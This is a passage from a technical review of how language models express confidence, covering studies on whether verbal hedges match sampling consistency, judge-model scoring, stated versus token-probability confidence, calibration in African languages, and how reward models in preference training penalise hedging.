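*MetaFaith* extended the test in 2025 to 16 models and ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each dataset. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and 14 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The datasets included trivia, school science and competition mathematics. Gemini 2.0 Flash also served as the judge, checking whether each further answer supported the assertion. An irrelevant answer counted as half. If 12 of 20 answers agree, 6 disagree and 2 are irrelevant, the consistency is 0.65.

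Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 for OLMo 2 7B to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Size made no obvious difference, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.52. Many of the models rarely hedged, with a mean decisiveness close to 1.

Many of the scores below 0.5, which *MetaFaith* describes as worse than random decisiveness, more likely come from empty bins. With all ten bins filled, even the worst possible hedging (complete doubt about consistent answers and complete certainty about inconsistent ones) would score about 0.25. Yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, and Tulu 3 8B scored 0.14 on SciQ's science questions.

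If empty bins counted as zero, a model that gave every answer decisively and with perfect consistency would score only 0.10, despite being perfectly faithful. This would also explain why the four Tulu models had lower cMFG on the datasets where they were more accurate (correlations from −0.48 to −0.61). On easy questions, too few answers are inconsistent enough to fill the lower bins.

*MetaFaith* also computed the correlation between decisiveness and consistency, which doesn't use bins. It did this for each model from the model's averages across datasets and prompts, and for 14 of the 16 models the correlation was not significantly different from zero. The exceptions were a Llama model without chat training (0.65) and an early training stage of Tulu 3 (0.40). Averages over whole datasets can hide some tracking from one question to the next, but these correlations are better evidence of a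 mismatch than the low cMFG scores.

### Newer models

In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested three stronger models on the same ten datasets. Their system prompt described the model as highly aware of its own confidence and asked for precise hedges, so the results are closer to the models' best performance than to their default performance. They turned off extended reasoning, or set it to the minimum if it couldn't be turned off.

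| Model | cMFG | cMFG\* | cMFG\* on the ten datasets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.62–0.82 | 78% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.55–0.77 | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.50–0.77 | 69% |

Gemini 3 Flash leads on the old score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain of 0.16 comes entirely from the change in calculation, and it might mean only that the model's consistency covers a narrow range. A model that never hedges, with consistency spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, would also score 0.70.

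GPT-5 scored lowest on PopQA (0.50) and SimpleQA (0.52), two sets of hard recall questions on which a model has the most reason to hedge. A model would likely score this low if it rarely hedged while the consistency of its answers varied widely.

Comparisons between these three models and the smaller ones in the same paper also need care. The ten cMFG\* scores that Liu and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 8B before training are identical to the ones that *MetaFaith* reported under the old cMFG, using the best prompt for each dataset, so they may not be cMFG\* scores. Newer models have since overtaken all three large ones, so these figures do not describe the leading models of late 2026.

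### Unprompted hedges and wrong answers

In ordinary use, few people tell a model to hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) tested five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, without such an instruction. Each model answered 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with a key detail removed. For example, one question asked for Geronimo's tribe, and its shortened version asked only for the tribe of "this chief". Human raters then coded the wording of every answer.

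Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge. The share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The models did hedge more often when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers against 11.1% of right ones. A hedge was therefore a real warning sign: hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. But hedges were too rare to sort the answers well. If a reader knows only whether an answer has a hedge, the AUROC is

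$$0.5 + \frac{0.247 - 0.111}{2} \approx 0.57$$

Sadi and colleagues used three levels of wording (hedged, qualified and assertive) and got 0.56, only a little better than guessing.

The shortened questions gave the models an obvious reason for doubt. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 33.7% of cases and guessed in the rest. The guesses were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. Yet the models hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to shortened questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 guesses mentioned the missing context or named the person or thing the model assumed was meant.

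These results concern factual calibration. A wrong answer without a hedge is still faithful if the model gives it every time, so the 75.3% figure does not measure how often answers were unfaithful. Sadi and colleagues had planned to test faithfulness directly by repeating the questions and measuring the consistency of the answers, but they did not run that part.

The coding also affects the headline figure. The raters put "likely" and "generally" in the same middle category as plain statements, so some of the "unhedged" answers contain such words. The raters' agreement on this column was poor at first, with a kappa of 0.498 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It reached 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the column again.

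With those reservations, the figures imply that the five models hedged roughly 17% of the answers they attempted, or about 14% counting only the complete questions. The 2024 models never hedged under a similar plain prompt. The questions differ too much for this comparison to prove a trend, but the finding that models don't hedge by default may no longer hold.

### The judge's scale

The faithfulness studies use a judge model to rate how decisive hedges are, and its prompt includes scored examples. The objection is that the ratings depend on those examples rather than on how readers understand the phrases. Yona and colleagues checked their judge by rewriting 100 answers to include phrases such as "highly likely". The judge's average scores broadly agreed with the percentages people had given those phrases in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey.

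A stricter check in *MetaFaith* was less favourable to the 2024 set-up, whose scores on 300 rewritten answers had a correlation of only 0.210 with the human averages. Scores from a new judge and prompt reached 0.665. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.884 for a newer judge on short texts. The weakness of the 2024 judge casts doubt on the precise scores of models told to hedge, but it does not undermine the main 2024 finding, because the unprompted answers had no hedges to misjudge.

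Even a high correlation does not fully answer the objection. It shows that the judge ranks phrases much as people do, but cMFG subtracts one number from another, so it depends on the actual values. In the examples that *MetaFaith* gives its judge, a sentence with "probably" scores 0.689 and one with "likely" scores 0.267. The sentences differ in other ways, but people in the survey gave both words a median of 70%. A judge that closely followed the "likely" example would penalise a model for writing "likely" at a consistency of 0.7, even though a survey respondent would expect that word there.

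The score for plain statements matters more, because most answers are plain statements. Judges score them at or near 1, but Tao and colleagues' raters gave one such sentence an average of 78 out of 100. If 0.78 were the right value in general, a model that never hedges would score 0.67 instead of 0.50 under the formula for constant decisiveness. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correlations between decisiveness and consistency are less vulnerable to this problem, because a uniform shift in the judge's scale doesn't change them.

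### Consistency as a stand-in for confidence

The other objection is that sampling consistency is only one proxy for the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues compared their automatic consistency scores with scores based on their own labels for 100 examples and found a correlation of 0.97. This shows that the judge counts contradictions accurately, but not that the count captures the model's confidence.

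How researchers obtain the extra answers can also distort the count. *MetaFaith* used beam search, which looks for the 20 most probable wordings instead of drawing answers at random. Each wording then counts equally, so an answer the model would almost never give can count as much as its most likely answer.

*MetaFaith* also tried other measures of confidence on PopQA with four models, including the probability of the whole answer, the probability the model assigns to "true" when shown its own answer, and several kinds of stated confidence. Nearly all the cMFG scores were below 0.5, and many were below 0.25, the score for the worst possible hedging, so empty bins probably distort this comparison too. The researchers kept sampling consistency partly because the alternatives matched decisiveness poorly. That reasoning is circular, because the benchmark is meant to test this match. Still, the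 benchmark's negative results come from the measure that made the models look best.

Gani and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. They applied three measures to the same written reasoning from models that work through a problem before answering. The first used token probabilities, the second combined token probabilities with the model's activations, and the third was sampling consistency, estimated by restarting the model from points within its reasoning. The averages below cover five datasets.

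| Measure of internal confidence | cMFG\*, DeepSeek-R1 8B | cMFG\*, QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Token probabilities and activations | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.660 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek's model is more faithful than QwQ by the first two measures but less faithful by the third. The correlations differ even more between measures. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with token-probability confidence but only 0.10 with sampling consistency.

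The 0.63 may overstate how well the wording reflects confidence in the claims. Token probabilities partly measure uncertainty about phrasing, and a hesitant sentence may have more possible continuations than a flat one, so hesitant wording could lower measured confidence as well as decisiveness. Consistency is also hard to measure in this setting, because a restarted model can take a different but equally valid next step, which the judge may count as a disagreement. Short factual answers avoid this problem, since two release years for the same film either match or conflict. The case that hedges fail to match consistency is therefore strongest for short answers, which also provide most of the evidence.

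## Whether a model uses hedges by a consistent rule of its own

Tests of faithful calibration interpret each hedge as a person would. Suppose a model always writes "perhaps" when about 90% of its samples agree. It would score badly because people take "perhaps" to mean much lower confidence, but anyone who knew the model's rule could read the word as 90%. Liu and Cohan consider this possibility. If a model's hedges follow a consistent rule of its own, a decoder (a table with the model's own value for each hedge) could recover the confidence behind them.

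### The model's own value for each hedge

Liu and Cohan call this value marker internal confidence (MIC). For a hedge $E$, a model $M$ and a dataset $D$, it is the average sampling consistency of the sentences that contain the hedge:

$$\mathrm{MIC}_{E,M,D} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s \,\ni\, E} \mathrm{conf}_M(s)$$

Here $S$ is the number of such sentences in the model's answers to $D$.

Suppose two models each write "perhaps" in four answers. The first model's answers have consistencies of 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, and the second's have 0.60, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. Both models have an MIC of 0.90 for "perhaps", but a decoder that reads the word as 0.90 is off by 0.025 on average for the first model and 0.15 for the second.

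Liu and Cohan calculated MICs for 13 models on 11 datasets. They prompted each model for a short answer with precise hedging and at most one hedge per sentence. They drew 20 more answers per question to measure consistency, and kept only hedges that a model used at least ten times. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

They tested the decoder by measuring how far each hedge's MIC from one set of questions was from the consistency of new sentences with the same hedge. The new questions came from either the same dataset or a different one. If all of a model's answers had a consistency of 0.9, the error would be low whatever words the model used, so a low error alone does not show that a code exists. They also measured how much the MICs differ between hedges (their standard deviation divided by their mean) and whether the hedges keep the same order across datasets (a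 rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread among hedges | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

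GPT-5's error more than doubles when the decoder comes from another dataset. For comparison, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of 0.25 if consistency were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors, but its hedges differ least from each other, so there is little to decode.

The high rank correlations in the fifth column look like good evidence for a code, but they come largely from the unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan removed these, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. A single item with a fixed place can make a short ranking look stable. If unhedged sentences always come first and $n-1$ hedges follow in random order, the expected correlation between two datasets is

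$$\frac{3}{n+1}$$

With three hedges, $n$ is 4 and the correlation is 0.6, even though the order of the hedges is random. Gemini 2.5 Flash's drop from 0.86 to 0.39 therefore means that it tells hedging from not hedging much more reliably than it tells one hedge from another. The clearest exception is Llama 3.3 70B, whose correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.80.

A model's hedged sentences can even be more consistent than its unhedged ones. On SciQ's science questions, GPT-5's sentences with "most likely" had an average consistency of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for its unhedged sentences.

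### How much a decoder recovers on one task

Liu and Cohan don't compare their errors with those of a guess that ignores the hedges, so an error of 0.11 within a dataset is hard to interpret. But they give the average and standard deviation of consistency for six of Qwen3 32B's hedges ("probably", "likely", "presumably", "apparently", "might" and "possibly"), which is enough for a rough comparison.

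Let $m_h$ and $\sigma_h$ be the average and standard deviation for hedge $h$, and $\bar m$ the average of the six $m_h$. If the six hedges are equally common, the typical (root-mean-square) errors are

$$\text{with the decoder: } \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_h \sigma_h^2} \qquad \text{always guessing } \bar m\text{: } \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}\sum_h \left[\sigma_h^2 + (m_h - \bar m)^2\right]}$$

| Dataset | MIC of "probably" | MIC of "possibly" | Error, always guessing the average | Error with the decoder |
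|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| SimpleQA (hard recall) | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| WNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Knowing which hedge Qwen3 32B chose hardly helps predict its internal confidence on the three datasets of factual questions. It helps more on HaluEval and WNLI, where the answer is yes or no. The 0.24 for "possibly" on HaluEval means that the model usually contradicted itself when asked again.

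The method may understate the differences between hedges by inflating the consistency values of weak ones. The judge model checks for contradictions between whole sentences, including their hedges, and "It might be Belgrade" conflicts less clearly with "It is Zagreb" than "It is Belgrade" does. For example, Qwen3 32B's sentence "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade" got a consistency of 1.0, although the model's average for "uncertain" on that dataset was 0.35. The list of hedges also includes some words that were not used as hedges. One of GPT-5's is "often", from a sentence about cold oceans, where it describes frequency rather than doubt.

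Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that described the model as having excellent awareness of its own confidence. This prompt made the hedges less distinct in all four models they tested. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread among hedges fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

### Defining a hedge by accuracy

A model's own rule could also tie hedges to correctness (factual calibration) rather than to its internal confidence (faithful calibration). *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a hedge as the share of answers containing it that are right. GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, and 20 of those answers were right, so the phrase has a value of 64.5%.

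One study tested seven models on seven datasets of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, including mathematics, medicine and law. It measured how often answers with each hedge were correct on training questions, then used that accuracy as the confidence for new answers with the same hedge. The average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 8.2 percentage points within a dataset and 17.7 points across datasets. Asking the models for a number instead gave an ECE of 16.6 points. Within a dataset, the hedge-based method had a lower error than the models' own numbers for every model except GPT-4o, but across datasets it had a higher error for six of the seven. The comparison within a dataset favours the hedge-based method, because it learned from answers already marked right or wrong and the models gave their numbers without that help.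 Its low ECE also shows only that a hedge's accuracy stays about the same on new questions.

The order of the hedges was also unstable, with an average rank correlation of 0.21 between datasets. The correlation was the same when Liu, Zong and colleagues raised the minimum number of uses per hedge from ten to 100. The spread among hedges shrank from 0.20 to 0.12, so some of the apparent differences in meaning were probably noise from small samples. "Fairly certain", for example, had only 31 answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 81%.

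One of their complaints about the models is less convincing. They expected some hedges to mark answers that are almost always wrong, but found a hedge with an accuracy below 10% in only 4 of 49 combinations of model and dataset. On a yes-or-no question, a pure guess is right half the time, and a model that was right less than 10% of the time when it wrote "maybe" would do better to give the opposite answer.

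The ranking of hedges can also change within one subject. For two models, Liu, Zong and colleagues compared the ranking on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with the ranking on the harder MATH-500. The correlations were only 0.38 and 0.26.

### A fitted table for GPT-4o

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) claims that models can give hedges private meanings. Its table for GPT-4o on SciQ lists a probability of 1.000 for "pretty sure", 0.355 for "very likely" and 0.000 for "likely". People rate "very likely" at about 0.85.

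These probabilities are neither measured accuracies nor measures of internal confidence. Duan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of hedging phrases to include in its answers, and assigned each phrase $i$ an adjustable weight $c_i$. The predicted chance that an answer $y$ is correct is the average weight of its $N_y$ phrases:

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{i=1}^{N_y} c_i$$

An optimiser then adjusted the weights to make these predictions better fit which answers were right. A penalty pulled the weights of similarly spelled phrases towards each other. When phrases appear together, the fit may not determine each phrase's weight. For example, if "sure" and "likely" always occurred in the same answers and half of those answers were right, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would predict correctness as well as weights of 1 and 0.

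The training set had 300 questions per dataset, and the GPT-4o table has 23 phrases. If each answer contains one phrase, that is an average of about 13 answers per phrase. The paper gives no counts for individual phrases, but it states that values for rare ones are unstable. In a separate test, increasing the training examples from 100 to 500 raised the AUROC from about 0.52 to 0.60, so 300 is probably too few for the weights to stabilize.

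The table itself gives further reasons for doubt:

- "I'm pretty sure" has a value of 0.742, although "pretty sure" has 1.000.
- Eight phrases share the value 0.355 exactly. One of them is "because", which isn't a hedge.
- Every value is a multiple of 1/31 to three decimal places. Accuracies based on different numbers of answers would not normally line up like this. It could happen if the optimiser moved the weights in a few equal steps and the results were then stretched to fill the range from 0 to 1. In that case, the 0.000 for "likely" would mean only that it had the lowest weight, not that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word.

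In a similar table for GPT-3.5 on medical questions, "likely" is at 0.997 and "highly likely" is at 0.008. It is hard to believe that the two phrases differ that much in meaning.

The weights can still be useful together even if they are individually unreliable. On SciQ, they predicted whether GPT-4o's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.66 for the token probability of a single answer. Weights fitted to one model also worked fairly well on others for the same dataset, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. This suggests that the models share some hedging patterns and makes it less likely that each uses a rule of its own, but it doesn't establish how much confidence "very likely" indicates in GPT-4o's answers.

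### Why a decoder would not travel

The average consistency of answers containing a given hedge can change between datasets even if the model follows a fixed rule. Suppose a model writes "possibly" when its consistency is below 0.8 and "probably" otherwise. Its "possibly" answers might average 0.4 on hard questions and 0.7 on easy ones. But within any dataset, they would average less than its "probably" answers, because every "possibly" answer is below 0.8 and no "probably" answer is.

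Qwen3 32B does not use hedges by a consistent rule across datasets. Its internal confidence averages 0.86 when it says "possibly" on SciQ, but 0.66 when it says "probably" on PopQA. No fixed confidence boundary between the two words can produce those averages. A decoder fitted to PopQA would assign "possibly" a confidence of 0.50, which would be too low by 0.36 on average for SciQ.

The model may instead follow a looser, relative rule. On each of the 11 datasets, "might" or "possibly" has the lowest average of the six hedges, and sometimes the two tie. These words seem to mark answers that are less consistent than usual for that kind of question. To turn them into a number, a reader would need to know how consistent the answers usually are, which changes with the difficulty of the questions. In Liu and Cohan's results, the correlation between a hedge's value and the model's accuracy across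 datasets was 0.66 for Qwen3 32B and 0.63 for GPT-5.

Translating a model's hedges into confidence levels would require repeated samples from that model on questions of the same kind and difficulty. Users don't have these samples, and in an ordinary conversation the topic and difficulty can change with every message. A developer who could collect such samples could also directly measure how consistently the model answers each new question, so the main advantage of using hedges would be that it takes less computation.

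## Stated confidence, token probabilities and the effect of preference training

Researchers can avoid having to interpret a model's hedging words by asking it for a number instead. A typical prompt asks for the model's best guess and the probability that the guess is correct. The number the model writes is its stated confidence, which researchers can compare directly with the probabilities the model computed for the same answer.

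### Two scores for the same answer

Suppose the model in the film example writes "1987" and then "Probability: 0.9". To get the other score, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, feed the model some text followed by its own answer and read off the probability of each answer token. They take the geometric mean over the answer's $n$ tokens, the usual correction for length:

$$c_{\mathrm{token}} = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\Bigr)^{1/n}$$

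With the earlier probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for "19" and "87", the score is $\sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.55$, well below the stated 0.9.

Researchers can then run three tests. The first measures association, or whether the two scores rise and fall together across answers, usually with a correlation. The second measures closeness, or how far apart the two scores are. The third measures factual calibration and uses only one of the scores.

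The table shows six answers from two imaginary models with the same token probabilities. Both state their confidence from 0 to 10.

| Token probability | Model A's stated score | Model B's stated score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.85 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 10 |
| **Correlation with token probability** | **0.89** | **−0.10** |
| **Average gap** | **0.08** | **0.25** |

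Model A twice puts neighbouring answers in the wrong order, but a one-point error matters little when the scores span five points. Model B's scores span only one point, so errors of the same size eliminate the correlation. Bunched scores can still correlate strongly with probability, but only if the model makes almost no errors. If B gave 10 to its three most probable answers and 9 to the others, the correlation would be 0.88. If a model always answers 9, the correlation can't be computed.

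Model B does worse than model A on association and closeness, but it can still have better factual calibration. If all six answers are right, model B's ECE is 0.05 and model A's is 0.35.

### Thirty models on ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran these tests on 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Sixteen were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 14 were instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained further to follow requests. Eight of the ten tasks had a fixed set of options. They included grammar, paraphrase, general knowledge and spotting a humorous misspelling of a name. The models answered up to 200 questions per task and rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

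Zhang and colleagues averaged stated confidence and token probability over each combination of model, task and prompt. Across these combinations, the two averages had a correlation of 0.48. Among the questions within a single combination, the correlation between the two scores averaged only 0.135, so one score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. This question-level correlation is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

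Even the 0.48 correlation comes partly from mixing two groups. Instruction-tuned models tend to average higher on both scores, so pooling all the settings creates a correlation that is much weaker or absent within each group.

| Measure | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across settings | 0.26 | −0.005 |
| Average correlation across single questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
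| Distance between the two scores | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The instruction-tuned models did slightly better on association between single questions, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054). They did worse on closeness and on factual calibration.

The association is weak largely because the scores bunch around a few values. Small base models often wrote 8 or 10 whatever the question, while large instruction-tuned models had token probabilities close to 1 on most questions. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the standard deviation of the stated scores fell from 1.23 to 0.71 points for the 14-billion-parameter base models, and the average correlation for each generation fell from 0.34 to 0.22. Across all settings, more widely spread scores went with a higher correlation but also with a larger gap between stated confidence and token probability.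 Using more of the scale lets a model rank its answers more finely, but it also lets the stated score fall further from the token probability.

The study offers only weak evidence for its conclusion that association is higher on easier tasks. The trend across all eight tasks is not significant (p = 0.49) and becomes significant only when the misspelling task is excluded.

On the two open-ended tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, reversed so that higher values meant more certainty. On TriviaQA's factual questions, the correlations for ten instruction-tuned models ranged from 0.15 to 0.59. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, most correlations were close to zero. These figures may be too low, because the worked examples in the prompts had random confidence scores. One correct example had a confidence of 0, which could have taught the models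 that the scores were arbitrary.

The researchers also added irrelevant remarks before the question for three of the models, which changed their stated scores. Praise raised the average score from 8.43 to 8.81 and cut its correlation with token probability from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism had a similar effect, as did nonsense, such as a remark about discussing philosophy with a toaster. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer made no significant difference.

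Stated confidence can be useful even when it is a weak signal. In a small separate test, GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times. Taking the most common answer gave an accuracy of 73.1%, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%.

### Which score better predicts correctness

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) compared stated certainty with token probabilities. Later papers reached different conclusions about which score was better. Kim and Kang cite one that found token probability better on less common questions and another that found agreement among samples better.

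The largest comparison is by Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They gave 80 models MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and asked for a short explanation, an answer with suitable hedging and a confidence from 0 to 100. They measured confidence in three ways, using the stated number, the token probability and a judge model's rating of the hedges. On average, the hedge ratings had the lowest calibration error (ECE) and best separated correct from incorrect answers (AUROC), though results for individual models were more mixed.

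| Model | ECE: number | ECE: token | ECE: hedges | AUROC: number | AUROC: token | AUROC: hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Grok 3 | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.228 | 0.149 | 0.218 | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.677 | 0.606 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.760 |

For the stronger models, hedges and numbers separate right answers from wrong ones about equally well. The large advantage for hedges comes from weak models such as Mistral 7B, and it probably has little to do with hedging. Tao and colleagues point out that small models often fail to follow the instructions, and that the judge gives low ratings to badly formed answers, many of which are wrong. The judge may also have recognised some errors, since it was given the question and the explanation and scored 79% on the same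 test. Belem and colleagues had already shown that a model's own beliefs can affect how it interprets a hedge.

Token probability was at a disadvantage for a different reason, which is that Tao and colleagues averaged it over the whole response. It therefore reflected the wording of the explanation as well as confidence in the answer. In a separate comparison on Qwen3 models, they measured sampling consistency by drawing ten further answers per question. For the 32-billion-parameter model, sampling consistency had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82, better than any of the three scores in the table.

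Kim and Kang showed how much depends on such choices. For each of 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets, they kept the answers, stated confidence and correctness labels fixed. They changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. One version had just the question and the word "Answer:". Another had the full prompt that had produced the answer, including the request for a confidence score.

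| Score | Average value | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence has a higher AUROC than token probability after the bare question and a lower one after the original prompt. The better score switched in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only cases where the result was statistically clear in both versions. It also switched in 8 under ECE. The average ECEs in the table are nearly identical, but the errors were mostly in opposite directions. Average token probability was below accuracy in 18 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt.

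Most of the change in AUROC appeared when the prompt asked for only a short guess, without mentioning confidence. This is probably because a chatbot given a bare question tends to start with a full sentence, such as "It came out in 1987", so the short answer "1987" gets a low probability because of its form. When a model must decide whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang recommend reading the token probability in the prompt that produced that answer. This also seems right for testing faithfulness, since those are the probabilities the model was using when it wrote the answer.

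Stated confidence is sensitive to wording too. When Kim and Kang gave models answers to rate, the standard form of a correct answer got 0.11 more confidence than an equally correct alternative name. Correct answers got only 0.06 more confidence than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs the correct answer got less.

Task difficulty also matters. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested small open models on five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the stated confidence of their five main models was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and the ECE of stated confidence was 0.29 to 0.58 higher than that of token probability. On the four easier benchmarks, the difference in ECE was usually close to zero or favoured stated confidence. Some replies contained no usable number. With one prompt version, Mistral 7B gave a readable confidence score for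 only 0.2% of the sentences in a sentiment test.

### African languages

Most of this evidence comes from English. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models on general-knowledge questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. Both scores were much worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones in these languages than in English.

| Measure | English | African languages |
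|---|---|---|
| AUROC of token probability | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.54 |

Stated confidence was also worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages, with an ECE of 0.56 against 0.43, while in English the two were about equal. The two scores came from separate prompts, and the models chose the same answer under both prompts on 73% of the African-language questions. The difference in ECE remained on those questions, so differing answers don't fully explain it.

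The models were only about half as accurate in the African languages as in English, and confidence is a poor guide to correctness on hard questions in any language. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap in AUROC for token probability almost disappeared. When he compared questions of equal difficulty in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, but accuracy was still lower in the African languages. The results therefore don't show whether the gap comes from weaker confidence signals or from the questions being harder for the models.

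The practical loss is large in either case. Suppose a model answers only the questions with the highest token probability and must keep its error rate no higher than in English. It could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions, whereas a perfect ranking of the same answers would let it answer 50.8%. Rescaling the probabilities cut their ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the 7.6% unchanged, because it did not reorder the answers.

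### Why preference training discourages doubt

Developers usually train chatbots on human preferences, through a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A reward model, typically a language model adapted to output a single number, learns to predict these choices. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

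In the standard form, which Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, the difference between two rewards determines the predicted chance that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2)\bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps 0 to 0.5 and large differences to values near 1. If hedged answers get lower rewards, training pushes the chatbot to hedge less, whatever its internal confidence.

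*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured this penalty in a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The study paired questions about capital cities with 30 phrases that chatbots commonly use to introduce an answer. The average reward was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident phrases and −1.86 for hedges such as "I think it's". If the formula above applies, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged wording gives the plain version a 99.7% predicted chance of being preferred. Only the wording changed, so it must have caused the difference. Confident phrases also scored far below plain statements, so this reward model penalises any comment on certainty, and penalises expressions of doubt the most.

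The preference data behind this reward model show a much weaker tendency to disfavor hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, and in direct comparisons hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones. This is only a correlation, and the hedged texts may also have been vaguer or less accurate. The reward model may have greatly amplified the small tendency in its data.

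Readers treat plain statements, the style that earned the highest reward, as a sign of certainty. In a separate experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed confidence.

Reward models also favor high confidence when it is stated as a number. Leng and colleagues added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of each answer and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for answers labeled as worse in the original preference data.

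### Correcting the reward model

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether the problem persists in newer reward models. Their five models included the leader of a major reward-model benchmark and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. They compared plain answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". For a reward model that can do the task, they argue, the rewards should follow this order:

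$$R(\text{correct}) \ge R(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge R(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge R(\text{wrong})$$

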